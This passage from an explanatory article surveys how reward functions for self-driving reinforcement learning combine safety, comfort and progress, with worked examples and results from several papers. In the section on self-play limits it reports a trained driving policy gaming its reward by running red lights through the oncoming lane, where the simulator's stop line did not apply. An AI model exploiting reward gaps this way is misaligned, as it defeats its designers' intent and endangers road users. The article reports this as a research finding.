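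Adding progress to the reward doubled the extended comfort score and raised the history comfort score by 16 points, although the reward still had no comfort term. A likely reason is that many plans are equally safe, so a reward for safety alone doesn't lead the planner to choose similar plans from one moment to the next. Rewarding progress narrows the choice. Rewarding what the car achieves therefore also improved how it drove, but adding comfort terms raised extended comfort by another 27 points.

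Even with the full reward, Li, Chang and colleagues needed an extra penalty for plans that clashed with the previous one. The penalty raised extended comfort from 53.8 to 77.2 but lowered progress from 89.3 to 84.1. A version of the planner trained only to imitate human drivers had the highest extended comfort of the three, at 80.5, and the highest EPDMS, at 86.2. Its progress, at 88.5, was slightly below that of the version without the penalty.

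## How can safety, comfort and speed be combined in one objective?

Penalising the ZTRS planner for changing its plans made its driving more consistent but reduced its progress. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the rule that combines several scores into one decision.

Suppose a planner has two plans to choose from, each with scores between 0 and 1. Plan A scores 0.9 for safety, 0.4 for comfort and 0.5 for progress. Plan B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Common rules disagree about which is better:

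| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1.8 | 2.4 | B |
| Sum with safety counted four times | 4.5 | 4.2 | A |
| Product of the three scores | 0.18 | 0.49 | B |
| Comfort plus progress, but zero if safety is below 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | A |
| Comfort plus progress, but zero if safety is below 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | B |
| Strict priority on safety | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

### Sums and gates

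In a weighted sum, a gain on one term can always make up for a loss on another. B leads A by 0.9 on comfort and progress combined but trails by 0.3 on safety, so A wins if safety has more than three times the weight of comfort and of progress.

Multiplying the scores penalizes very low ones more, because a zero on any of them makes the total zero. B still gets the higher total here, because its safety score is two thirds of A's, while A's comfort score is less than half of B's.

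A gate is a factor that becomes zero when a plan fails a test. PDMS has gates for collisions and leaving the road, and CaRL's reward is progress multiplied by penalty factors. The BehaviorBench score is zero unless the car reaches its goal, stays on the road and causes no collision. If the car meets these conditions, Distelzweig and colleagues give lane alignment half the weight, lane centring 30 per cent and comfort 20 per cent.

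Gates prevent a smooth ride from offsetting a crash in the score, but they do not rank failures by severity. If a light scrape and a full-speed crash both score zero, the score gives the car no incentive to brake once a collision is unavoidable.

### Why a large weight is not a priority

Under a strict priority, the planner compares plans on safety first and uses comfort and progress only to choose between plans that are exactly equally safe. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

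No finite weight can give safety strict priority over the other terms when safety can take any value. Suppose safety has a weight of 1,000 and the other terms have a weight of 1. A plan that is safer by 0.0001 gains only 0.1 points, so it loses to a plan that is ahead by 0.9 on comfort and progress. With any weight W, a safety advantage smaller than 0.9 / W loses to that same lead.

If safety scores came only in steps of 0.1, any safety weight above 20 would work, because the smallest safety advantage would outweigh the largest possible deficit on the other terms, which is 2 points. This does not help much in reinforcement learning, which maximises averages, because a policy can change the probability of a crash by any amount even though a single drive either ends in a crash or doesn't.

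No other formula can put safety strictly before progress in a single score either, when safety can take any value between 0 and 1. If such a score existed, it would rise at each safety level from a lower value at no progress to a higher value at full progress. These ranges could not overlap, because any plan at a higher safety level must beat every plan at a lower one. Each range would contain a fraction, so every safety level would have a fraction of its own. Mathematicians can put all fractions in a numbered list, so they could list the safety levels too. But they have proved that no such list can hold all the numbers between 0 and 1, so the score cannot exist.

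Few people would want a strict priority on a continuous safety score. Comfort and progress would count only when two options were exactly equally safe, which would almost never happen, so a car would stay parked if that were even slightly safer than driving.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible kind of priority, which they used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule gives each possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies fully. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more.

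If safety ranks above comfort and progress, A is better than B, even if nobody has ranked comfort against progress. If none of the three ranks above another, A and B are incomparable and the planner may choose either. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other rule, it is a strict priority order.

Ties can be common because full compliance scores exactly zero. A clearance rule might score zero for every plan that stays at least a metre from obstacles, so the choice among those plans would depend on lower-ranked rules. Violation scores also cover unavoidable collisions, which a gate neglects. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so slowing down before such a collision would still improve the score.

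In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or swing out over the lane line on a shorter or a longer path. The rulebook ranks avoiding a blocked path highest and keeping the path short lowest. Clearance and lane keeping come in between, with neither ranked above the other. Under these rules, stopping is the worst option and the shorter swing is better than the longer one, but the order of squeezing past and swinging out is left open. The designer can settle it by ranking lane keeping above clearance, which makes the car squeeze past, or below it, which makes the car swing out.

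Designers can refine a rulebook by adding a priority, adding a new rule at the bottom, or merging rules of equal rank, for instance into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an existing preference. A company could therefore write one international rulebook and add local rules to it.

A ranking can also settle contested questions. In another example, avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits an obstacle in its lane rather than swerving into an oncoming vehicle.

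### Limits instead of weights

It may be easier to say how much safety is enough than what safety is worth. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit d for the average safety score J_S. The learner then maximises the average of everything else, J_R, without letting J_S fall below d. The usual method combines the two as

J_R + λ(J_S − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that changes during training. The learner adjusts its policy to raise this total and then updates the multiplier:

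λ ← max(0, λ − η(J_S − d)),

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is less safe than the limit and falls while it is safer.

Suppose the limit is 0.7 and the choice is again between A and B. When λ is below 3, B has the higher total, so average safety is 0.6 and λ rises. When λ is above 3, A has the higher total, so average safety is 0.9 and λ falls. The multiplier therefore hovers around 3, the break-even weight in the weighted sum. The best policy chooses A one time in three, which gives an average safety of 0.7.

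If rain then lowers B's safety score to 0.5, a learner with this limit would take each plan half the time to keep the average at 0.7. With a fixed weight of 2.9, it would instead always choose B in dry weather and A in rain. A weighted sum fixes how much comfort and speed the learner will give up for a given gain in safety, so the level of safety can change with conditions. Under a constraint, that trade-off changes as needed to keep average safety at the limit.

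However, the limit applies only to the average. In dry weather, two thirds of the drives have a safety score of 0.6, and the passengers in those drives gain nothing from the safer ones. A designer who wants every drive to meet the limit needs a gate.

Gates can also select compromises that no weighted sum would. Suppose plan C scores 0.75 for safety, 0.65 for comfort and 0.6 for progress. A safety gate at 0.7 rules out B, and C then beats A because it has more comfort and progress. The averages of A's and B's scores are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.7, all at least as high as C's, so under any weighted sum either A or B scores at least as high as C.

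### What a reward on single steps cannot express

Most rewards are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always find a Markov reward that captures a given task. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of drives. For each type, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a matching reward if one exists.

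Suppose a car can drive fast or slowly on each of two stretches of road. Passengers are happy with either speed throughout, but dislike a change of pace. Let the rewards for driving fast and slowly be f₁ and s₁ on the first stretch, and f₂ and s₂ on the second. For the total reward to match the passengers' preferences, f₁ + f₂ and s₁ + s₂ must each be greater than both f₁ + s₂ and s₁ + f₂. This is impossible, because both pairs of totals add up to f₁ + f₂ + s₁ + s₂.

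The problem disappears if the state on the second stretch includes the speed on the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes follow-up work that resolves one of the original counterexamples by constructing a richer state.

Jerk needs the same remedy, because it depends on the previous acceleration as well as the current one. In Zhu and colleagues' car-following task, the state contained the gap and the speeds but not the previous acceleration. The simulator could calculate the jerk penalty, but the network's inputs did not show whether braking at 2 m/s² would maintain the car's current deceleration or cause a jolt. The network could still drive smoothly because its inputs usually changed slowly.

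A rule that the car must stop for three seconds requires a timer in the state. Without it, a car that stopped half a second ago and a car that stopped three seconds ago are in the same state, so both get the same reward for moving off.

Adding memory does not remove every limit on what a reward can express. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out when a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

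Extra memory may not be enough when passengers care about risk. Suppose they are equally happy with a service that always takes 20 minutes and one that always takes 30, because they can plan around either, but less happy with one that picks between the two times by coin flip each morning. Under any reward, the random service's average return is halfway between those of the other two. A reward that ranks the two predictable services equally therefore can't rank the random one lower.

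The same reasoning applies to the constraint on average safety. Any single reward that makes the mixture of A and B optimal also makes B alone optimal, although B alone violates the constraint.

### Priorities with a tolerance

Researchers have begun to build priorities into the learner itself. A learner's estimates of future reward are noisy, so if it follows strict priorities it could act on meaningless differences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Pr-IQN, which avoids this by treating small differences as ties.

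The network has a separate output for each objective. For every action, each output estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. The choice of action then proceeds as follows:

1. For one objective, put the estimates on a common scale and find the best return that any action offers at each point of the range, from the unluckiest outcomes to the luckiest.
2. Score each action by its average distance from this ideal.
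3. If two actions' scores differ by more than a tolerance, the better action dominates the other. Otherwise the pair stays undecided.
4. Remove dominated actions and compare the undecided pairs on the next objective. A lower priority cannot overturn a decision made at a higher one.
5. Choose at random among the actions that remain at the end.

During training, the learner also ignores the removed actions when it estimates future returns.

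If the scores of plans A and B were already on the method's common scale, A would win with a tolerance of 0.2, because its safety lead is 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.4, the two plans would tie on safety and B would win on comfort.

If small differences count as ties, adding an option that the car does not use can change its choice. Suppose the car compares plans on safety, then progress, then comfort. A beats B on safety, B beats C on progress, and C beats A on comfort, each by more than the tolerance, and all other differences count as ties. If only B and C are available, the car takes B for its better progress. If A is available too, A eliminates B on safety, and the car takes C because it is more comfortable than A. This could never happen if each plan had a single fixed score.

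Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. They ranked safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings at three traffic densities, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 | 51.3 | 43.4 |
| Weighted sum, with as many outputs as Pr-IQN | 70.4 | 53.2 | 49.8 |
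| One output per objective, averaged | 59.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3 | 58.0 | 45.5 |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6 | 67.9 | 63.7 |

In the densest traffic, the collision rate fell from 53.8 per cent with the weighted sum to 35.3 per cent with the smaller tolerance. Most of the benefit came from applying the priorities when choosing actions. When training did not use them, success rates were still 81.6, 64.6 and 61.2 per cent, with slightly fewer collisions, but the car left the road more often. Leaving risk and lane keeping unranked against each other gave similar results to the full ranking, as long as training used the priorities.

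The baselines used one set of weights, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. It is also unclear whether comfort, which Abouelazm and colleagues ranked last, got better or worse, because they report rewards only for the three highest priorities.

### One network, many weights

Reward conditioning keeps the weighted sum but leaves the choice of weights until after training. The network takes the weights as an input and trains on many combinations of them, so a single network can drive in many styles.

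The largest published example is GigaFlow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Up to 150 agents share a simulated town, and one network controls them all. At the start of each episode, the simulator gives every agent its own random reward weights. The collision weight lies between 0 and 3, the red-light weight between 0 and 1, and the comfort weight between 0 and 0.1. The comfort penalty applies separately to forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk when each exceeds a set limit. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, which ten comfort violations cancel for an agent with the highest comfort weight, while an agent with a weight of 0.001 would need a thousand violations to lose it.

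Each agent observes its own reward weights but not those of other agents, so it must cope with neighbours that may drive cautiously, hurry or run red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some agents temporarily unable to detect other vehicles and made others brake at random moments.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that it cost less than $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 in total. The network was trained without any human driving data. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan with reactive traffic, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner in their comparison, and its comfort score was 96.4. On CARLA's Longest6 routes it scored 92, compared with 83 for the best earlier planner when they ran it themselves.

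Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but it has terms for comfort, lane position, direction and reversing. It is simple in that they did not have to find the right weight for each term before training.

With the weights set for careful driving, the agents averaged 3 million km between incidents in a simulation where every other driver was a copy of the same careful policy. Because of this, the figure is not comparable with the average for American drivers, which is about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police.

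Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried 200 random weight settings in nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths to see which weights matter. The preferred position within the lane explained most of the variation, and comfort ranked fourth. They suggest adjusting the weights after training until the car drives like a chosen human driver.

Distelzweig and colleagues consider reward conditioning a convincing remedy for policies that fail in unfamiliar traffic, but they point out that it takes a huge amount of training and that designers must still choose the range for each weight.

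### A cautious driver with a rougher ride

Distelzweig and colleagues used the same technique to create three drivers for BehaviorBench from a single network:

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Time-to-collision threshold (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |

In busy scenes with rule-based traffic, the aggressive driver collided most often, while the normal and cautious drivers collided equally rarely. But the cautious driver broke the comfort limits much more often than the normal one, even though its comfort weight was more than twice as high. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that the low speed limit often forced it to slow down, and that the 8-second threshold made it constantly adjust its speed to keep a wide gap.

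The size of the penalties supports this explanation. A driver loses 0.1 points for each step spent above the speed limit, and the same for each step below the time-to-collision threshold. The cautious driver loses only 0.033 points per step for breaking one comfort limit. Suppose it is travelling at 15 m/s when its speed limit is 10 m/s. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the comfort limit, it takes about 17 steps to slow down and loses 1.7 points for speeding. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it takes ten steps and loses 1 point for speeding and 0.33 for discomfort. This driver therefore loses fewer points by braking harder, even before counting jerk.

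Distelzweig and colleagues also changed the normal driver's settings one at a time. Halving its speed limit raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 4.83 per drive, almost as many as with no comfort penalty. Removing the time-to-collision threshold lowered comfort violations to 0.23 per drive but raised the collision rate from 3.7 to 4.8 per cent. Cutting the weight for lane alignment to a fiftieth of its value had almost no effect on alignment, probably because other terms already kept the car pointing along the lane. A weight's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate what changing it will do.

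### What the weights cannot change

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found similar limits in a smaller replication, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies with random reward weights on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. Agents with a very low weight for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference. At 0.25, the penalty for hitting the edge of the road once is already at least as large as the reward for reaching a waypoint.

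Other drivers' weights mattered too. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the two vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with the roughly 19 per cent expected if weights had no effect. When one vehicle's weight was that low, the other's made little difference, which suggests that even a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a reckless one.

The policies scored about 30 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for GigaFlow. They had much less training and networks about a tenth of the size, but the reward also caused some of the failures. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by one policy. In about 16 per cent of them, the car avoided the penalty by entering the junction through the oncoming lane, which the simulator's stop line did not cover. The red-light weight was already at its maximum in this test, and raising it further would only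 have increased the incentive to use the oncoming lane.

A designer also cannot increase the weight of a term that has been left out. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, and the car stopped in 39 per cent of the 64 test scenes where someone was waiting at a crossing.

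## Can good manner come from outside the reward?

A designer can leave manner out of the reward and supply it another way. The main options are to limit what the controls can do, add safety rules that override the learned policy, and train on recordings of human driving.

### Limits on the controls

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) removed uncomfortable actions from the car's choices instead of penalising them. They used PufferDrive, the simulator behind BehaviorBench, with a simple reward for reaching a goal without colliding or leaving the road. In PufferDrive's standard set-up, the network picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering rates every tenth of a second, and can go from full braking to full throttle in one step.

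The comfort limits cap forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, forward jerk and sideways jerk. A "normal" set reflects what seated passengers tolerate, and an "aggressive" set reflects the extremes of human driving. Cars trained without limits broke even the aggressive set on far more than a quarter of their steps. Their worst jerk was about 46 times the limit.

Clipping any action that exceeds such limits, the obvious way to enforce them, works badly at high speed. At constant speed and small steering angles, sideways jerk is roughly v² × steering rate / wheelbase (the distance between the axles). Suppose the wheelbase is 2.7 m, the jerk limit is 2 m/s³, and the 13 available steering rates run from −0.6 to 0.6 radians per second in steps of 0.1. At 5 m/s the car may steer at up to 0.216 radians per second, so clipping leaves five of the rates unchanged. At 20 m/s the limit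 falls to 0.0135 radians per second, and clipping reduces the 13 rates to three: left at the limit, no change, and right at the limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this grid collapse.

Their adaptive grid avoids it by recalculating the choices at every step:

1. Test 17 steering rates and calculate which accelerations each one allows. The two depend on each other, because speeding up in a bend increases the sideways acceleration.
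2. Find the largest block of steering rates and accelerations in which every combination is within the limits.
3. Spread the 7 × 13 choices over that block. The middle choice repeats the previous action if that is still allowed.

In the example at 20 m/s, the car would again have 13 different steering rates, only 0.00225 radians per second apart. But the same choice now produces different movements in different situations, so the network also receives the previous action and the edges of the block as inputs.

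Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the cars on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes and averaged the results over three training runs:

| Controls | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comfort limits | 98.7 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Aggressive limits, clipped | 96.8 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| Aggressive limits, adaptive | 96.9 | 1.65 | 0.71 |
| Normal limits, clipped | 92.5 | 2.12 | 1.22 |
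| Normal limits, adaptive | 92.7 | 2.27 | 1.15 |

Both methods almost eliminated comfort violations. For the adaptive grid, the paper's abstract gives a rate below 1 per cent, while its conclusion gives a rate below 0.01 per cent. The adaptive grid did only slightly better than clipping overall, and it collided slightly more often under the normal limits. Grid collapse may matter more in tight manoeuvres, such as a slalom course that the car using the adaptive grid completed within the limits.

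The comfort limits more than tripled the collision rate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that the rate without limits is misleadingly low, because those cars avoided collisions through abrupt, last-second manoeuvres that almost no human driver would choose and no passenger would accept. But people do drive outside the normal limits, so the rise in collisions from 1.65 to 2.27 per cent when the limits were tightened from aggressive to normal is a real loss of safety.

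A hard limit on braking can prevent a car from stopping in time in an emergency. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s may brake at no more than 3 m/s², with a jerk of at most 2 m/s³. It needs about 48 m to stop, whereas immediate braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 14 m. A comfort penalty in the reward would discourage hard braking but still allow it. The designer could lift the hard limit in emergencies, but would then have to define an emergency.

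Limits also don't encourage a gentler ride than they require. The adaptive car spent about 74 per cent of its steps accelerating or braking harder than the normal limits allow, but within the aggressive ones. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore recommend combining limits with a reward that favours a better driving style within them. The designer still has to specify comfort, but as five measurable numbers instead of a weight. Human drivers supply those limits implicitly in NoRD's fixed set of recorded movements.

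### Penalties for very rare crashes

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue that safety should be a hard constraint because a crash penalty is a poor signal to learn from. Suppose a drive earns a return between −1 and 1 if there is no crash, and −r if there is. If the probability of a crash is p, crashes lower the average return by about pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, the car can gain more by overtaking recklessly than it loses through crashes. Keeping the crash probability down to p therefore requires r to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the return is then about pr², which is even larger than r, so the return is a noisy signal to learn from.

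For example, suppose p is one in a million and r is 10 million. Crashes then lower the average return by 10 points, but the standard deviation between drives is about 10,000 points. Estimating the average to within 0.1 points would take around 10 billion drives. A learner that adjusts its policy by comparing returns would struggle to detect anything else that matters, such as smoother overtaking. It would also need a million drives, on average, to experience one crash.

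Their solution divides the work between a learned policy and a planner that does not learn. The policy chooses a target speed, a position across the road and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. Given those choices, the planner finds the best path that stays on the road and does not come close to any other vehicle's predicted position. Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid planner also combines learning with rules.

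Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a stretch of road where traffic merges from both sides. They moved only safety out of the reward, which still covered smooth driving and the comfort of other drivers. They describe the result as a demonstration, and they used proprietary software and did not compare the method with others.

More recent results weaken the argument. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' careful agents drove 3 million km between incidents in simulation, although the collision weight in training never exceeded 3 and reaching a goal earned 1 point. A crash penalty has to be enormous only if driving safely means giving up a lot of other reward, which was apparently not the case in their simulated traffic.

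Large-scale simulation also provides far more crashes to learn from, though not enough of the rarest ones. The agents trained for about 83 million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later proposed a target of one fatality per billion hours. An event that rare would probably never have occurred during training. Penalising near misses would give more frequent feedback, but a designer would have to define a near miss.

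### A formula for a safe gap

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-systems company Mobileye, sets out a system of hard rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS formalises five: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

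For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed and ρ is the follower's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the leader suddenly brakes at B while the follower accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's.

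Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The gap must be 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. That is a headway of 2.8 seconds, more than twice the average of Zhu and colleagues' car-following controller. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe gap (m) | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 2.8 |
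| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 | 2.0 |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 | 1.8 |
| Leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 | 2.4 |
| Leader can stop instantly | 81.5 | 4.1 |

The safety check in Zhu and colleagues' experiments is a special case of the same formula. It assumes no acceleration during the response time and braking of 3 m/s² for both cars, which would give a gap of only 20 m here.

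If the gap becomes too small, the follower has one response time to react, then must brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the leader never reverses or brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify the rule for movement along the lane. Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits only an average, whereas RSS applies at every moment. RSS still can't prevent every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from driving into it.

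Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values in the formula. A larger B covers more emergencies but requires longer gaps. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where the safest car would crawl in case a child ran out. People drive faster than that because society accepts some risk in return for getting around. RSS therefore replaces the choice of a weight for safety with a choice of reasonable assumptions, which the public can debate more easily.

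RSS does not make the ride comfortable. In the example, if the gap falls even slightly below 56.5 m, the follower must brake at 4 m/s² or more once its response time is over. A comfort term in the reward could teach the car to keep a larger gap so that it seldom has to brake this hard. A hard comfort limit would conflict with the rule. If the car could brake at no more than 3 m/s², b would have to be 3 and the safe gap would grow to 76.7 m, even without a limit on jerk.

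Companies now combine learning with separate safety checks. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Mobileye trains driving decisions by reinforcement learning in simulation, while a fast layer in the car manages immediate safety. Waymo (2026) describes an independent system in its cars that checks every planned path against physical constraints and traffic law. That system also uses AI, so a proof like the one for RSS would not automatically cover it. Neither description shows how much the safety layer improves on the learned policy alone.

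### Human driving plus a simple reward

Recorded driving can supply habits that nobody has written down as rules. At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

average return + λ × average log-probability of the human's actions.

The second part gives the policy a higher score for assigning a high probability to what the human driver did, and λ sets how much this counts. Imitation guides the policy where there are many recordings, but in unusual situations the policy has to rely more on the reward, which covers only collisions and leaving the road.

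Even this simple reward contains a safety margin. The car loses points when it comes within 1 m of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the penalty grows as the distance shrinks. Lu and colleagues found that this worked better than penalising only collisions and road departures.

They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The table shows the percentage of ten-second test scenes in which the car collided or left the road, and its progress as a percentage of the human driver's:

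| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8 | 3.6 | 98 |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2 | 2.5 | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3 | 5.6 | 71 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 2.8 | 88 |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to 38 per cent fewer failures in the hardest scenes than the better of the two imitation methods, but slightly more failures across all scenes. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. Adding imitation brought the steering and acceleration close to those of human drivers, although the reward had no comfort term.

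However, the combined policy made less progress than either imitation method. A small reward for progress recovered much of the loss without making the car much less safe. The policy also learned traffic rules only by imitation, and imperfectly. Seven of 40 sampled failures involved entering another lane wrongly, compared with none in 40 failures of the better imitation method. Lu and colleagues had to choose λ by hand, so the designer still decided how much human manners should count.

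### How little human data is enough?

Newer methods start with self-play and use human driving as a reference. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to create realistic traffic for simulators. It penalises the difference between the policy's action probabilities, π, and those of a model trained on human driving, h. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of π × ln(π / h) over all actions.

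Suppose the human model brakes gently 90 per cent of the time and hard the other 10 per cent. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that reverses the human proportions has a divergence of 1.76. The penalty thus discourages habitual harshness but still allows hard braking when enough reward is at stake, which is an advantage over a fixed comfort limit in an emergency.

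With only the task reward, Chang and colleagues' policy scored 0.70 for realism. Adding the KL penalty raised this to 0.73. Removing the reward for reaching a goal while keeping the penalties for collisions and leaving the road gave 0.74, so human driving had also replaced part of the task reward. Rewarding the policy for choosing likely human actions did not help (0.69). That reward favours the most common action in each situation, but people vary in what they do.

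Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, needed only 30 minutes of recorded driving for the anchor. Their reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training covered about 63 years of simulated driving and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. They then tested the policies among replayed human drivers:

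| Measure | Without human data | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road (%) | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| Collisions caused by the car (%) | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Left the road (%) | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The overall success rate hardly changed, but the anchored car no longer rushed to its goal, so the average drive took 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Videos showed it keeping larger gaps, giving way at junctions and not cutting in. In a comparison of crash severity, the share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23 to 2 per cent. More human data brought little further improvement.

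The anchored policy still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the 200 hardest scenes, though in some of those scenes a collision was almost impossible to avoid. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know how sensitive the method is to the quality of the anchor. Half an hour of ordinary driving is unlikely to include an emergency stop, so the policy has to learn to make one from the reward, while the anchor pulls it towards ordinary driving.

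How strongly the planner is tied to imitation also matters. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a small term for staying close to an imitation-trained planner did not stop plans from becoming inconsistent. *Apollo World* (2026) uses stronger ties. It applies a KL penalty and continues to train on human actions and movements during reinforcement learning. Its reward also penalises insufficient clearance and departures from recorded motion, so manner does not come from imitation alone.

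With all these methods, whoever selects the recordings helps decide how the car will drive. Customs differ between cities, and collecting new recordings everywhere would be expensive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead adapts an existing policy through practice in simulation with a simple reward. This made driving in the new cities more successful and more realistic, but the policy could not learn a local custom that affects neither the reward nor the simulated traffic.

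## Can the manner of driving be learned from people?

Imitation copies what drivers did without identifying what they were trying to achieve. If a program could work out the reward that people seem to drive for, a car could maximise it even where nobody has recorded a drive. The designer would also no longer have to guess how much extra travel time a more comfortable ride is worth.

### Working backwards from a drive

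Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that recorded drives would maximise. Suppose a driver wants to change speed quickly but dislikes acceleration, so that each second of the manoeuvre carries a penalty of 1 + wa², where a is a constant acceleration and w is the weight the driver gives to comfort. Changing speed by D takes D/a seconds, so the total penalty is D(1/a + wa), which is lowest when a = 1/√w. A driver who usually accelerates at 1 m/s² therefore behaves as if w were 1, and one who usually accelerates at 2 m/s² behaves as if w were 0.25.

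Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as jerk and distance from other cars. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner doesn't need to find the true weights. If its average total for each feature matches the human driver's, both get the same return under any weights, including the driver's own. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

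1. Find the weights under which the human outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Train a new policy on the reward with those weights.
3. Stop if the new policy's feature totals are close to the human's.

In a simple motorway simulator, a program learned several driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each, including one that avoided collisions and one that hit as many cars as possible. The program's car was faster than all other traffic and could steer into any lane or onto the verge.

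The collision-seeking driver shows a weakness of the method, which assumes that people meant to do whatever they did. If a distracted driver notices a queue late and brakes at 2 m/s², the calculation above still gives a comfort weight of 0.25. The method would likewise treat the headways in the Shanghai recordings, some as short as 0.43 seconds, as the gaps drivers intended to leave.

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings from a real car. They fitted separate weights for different drivers, using features such as acceleration, jerk, lane position and distance to other vehicles, but they had to choose those features themselves. If they had included only lane position and distance, a policy could have matched the human on both and still given a much rougher ride. Inverse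 reinforcement learning can therefore find the weight for comfort only if the designer has included a feature that measures it.

### Choosing between two drives

People can often recognise good driving that they don't practise themselves. Preference learning shows them two drives, A and B, asks which is better, and fits a reward to the answers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the two returns into a probability:

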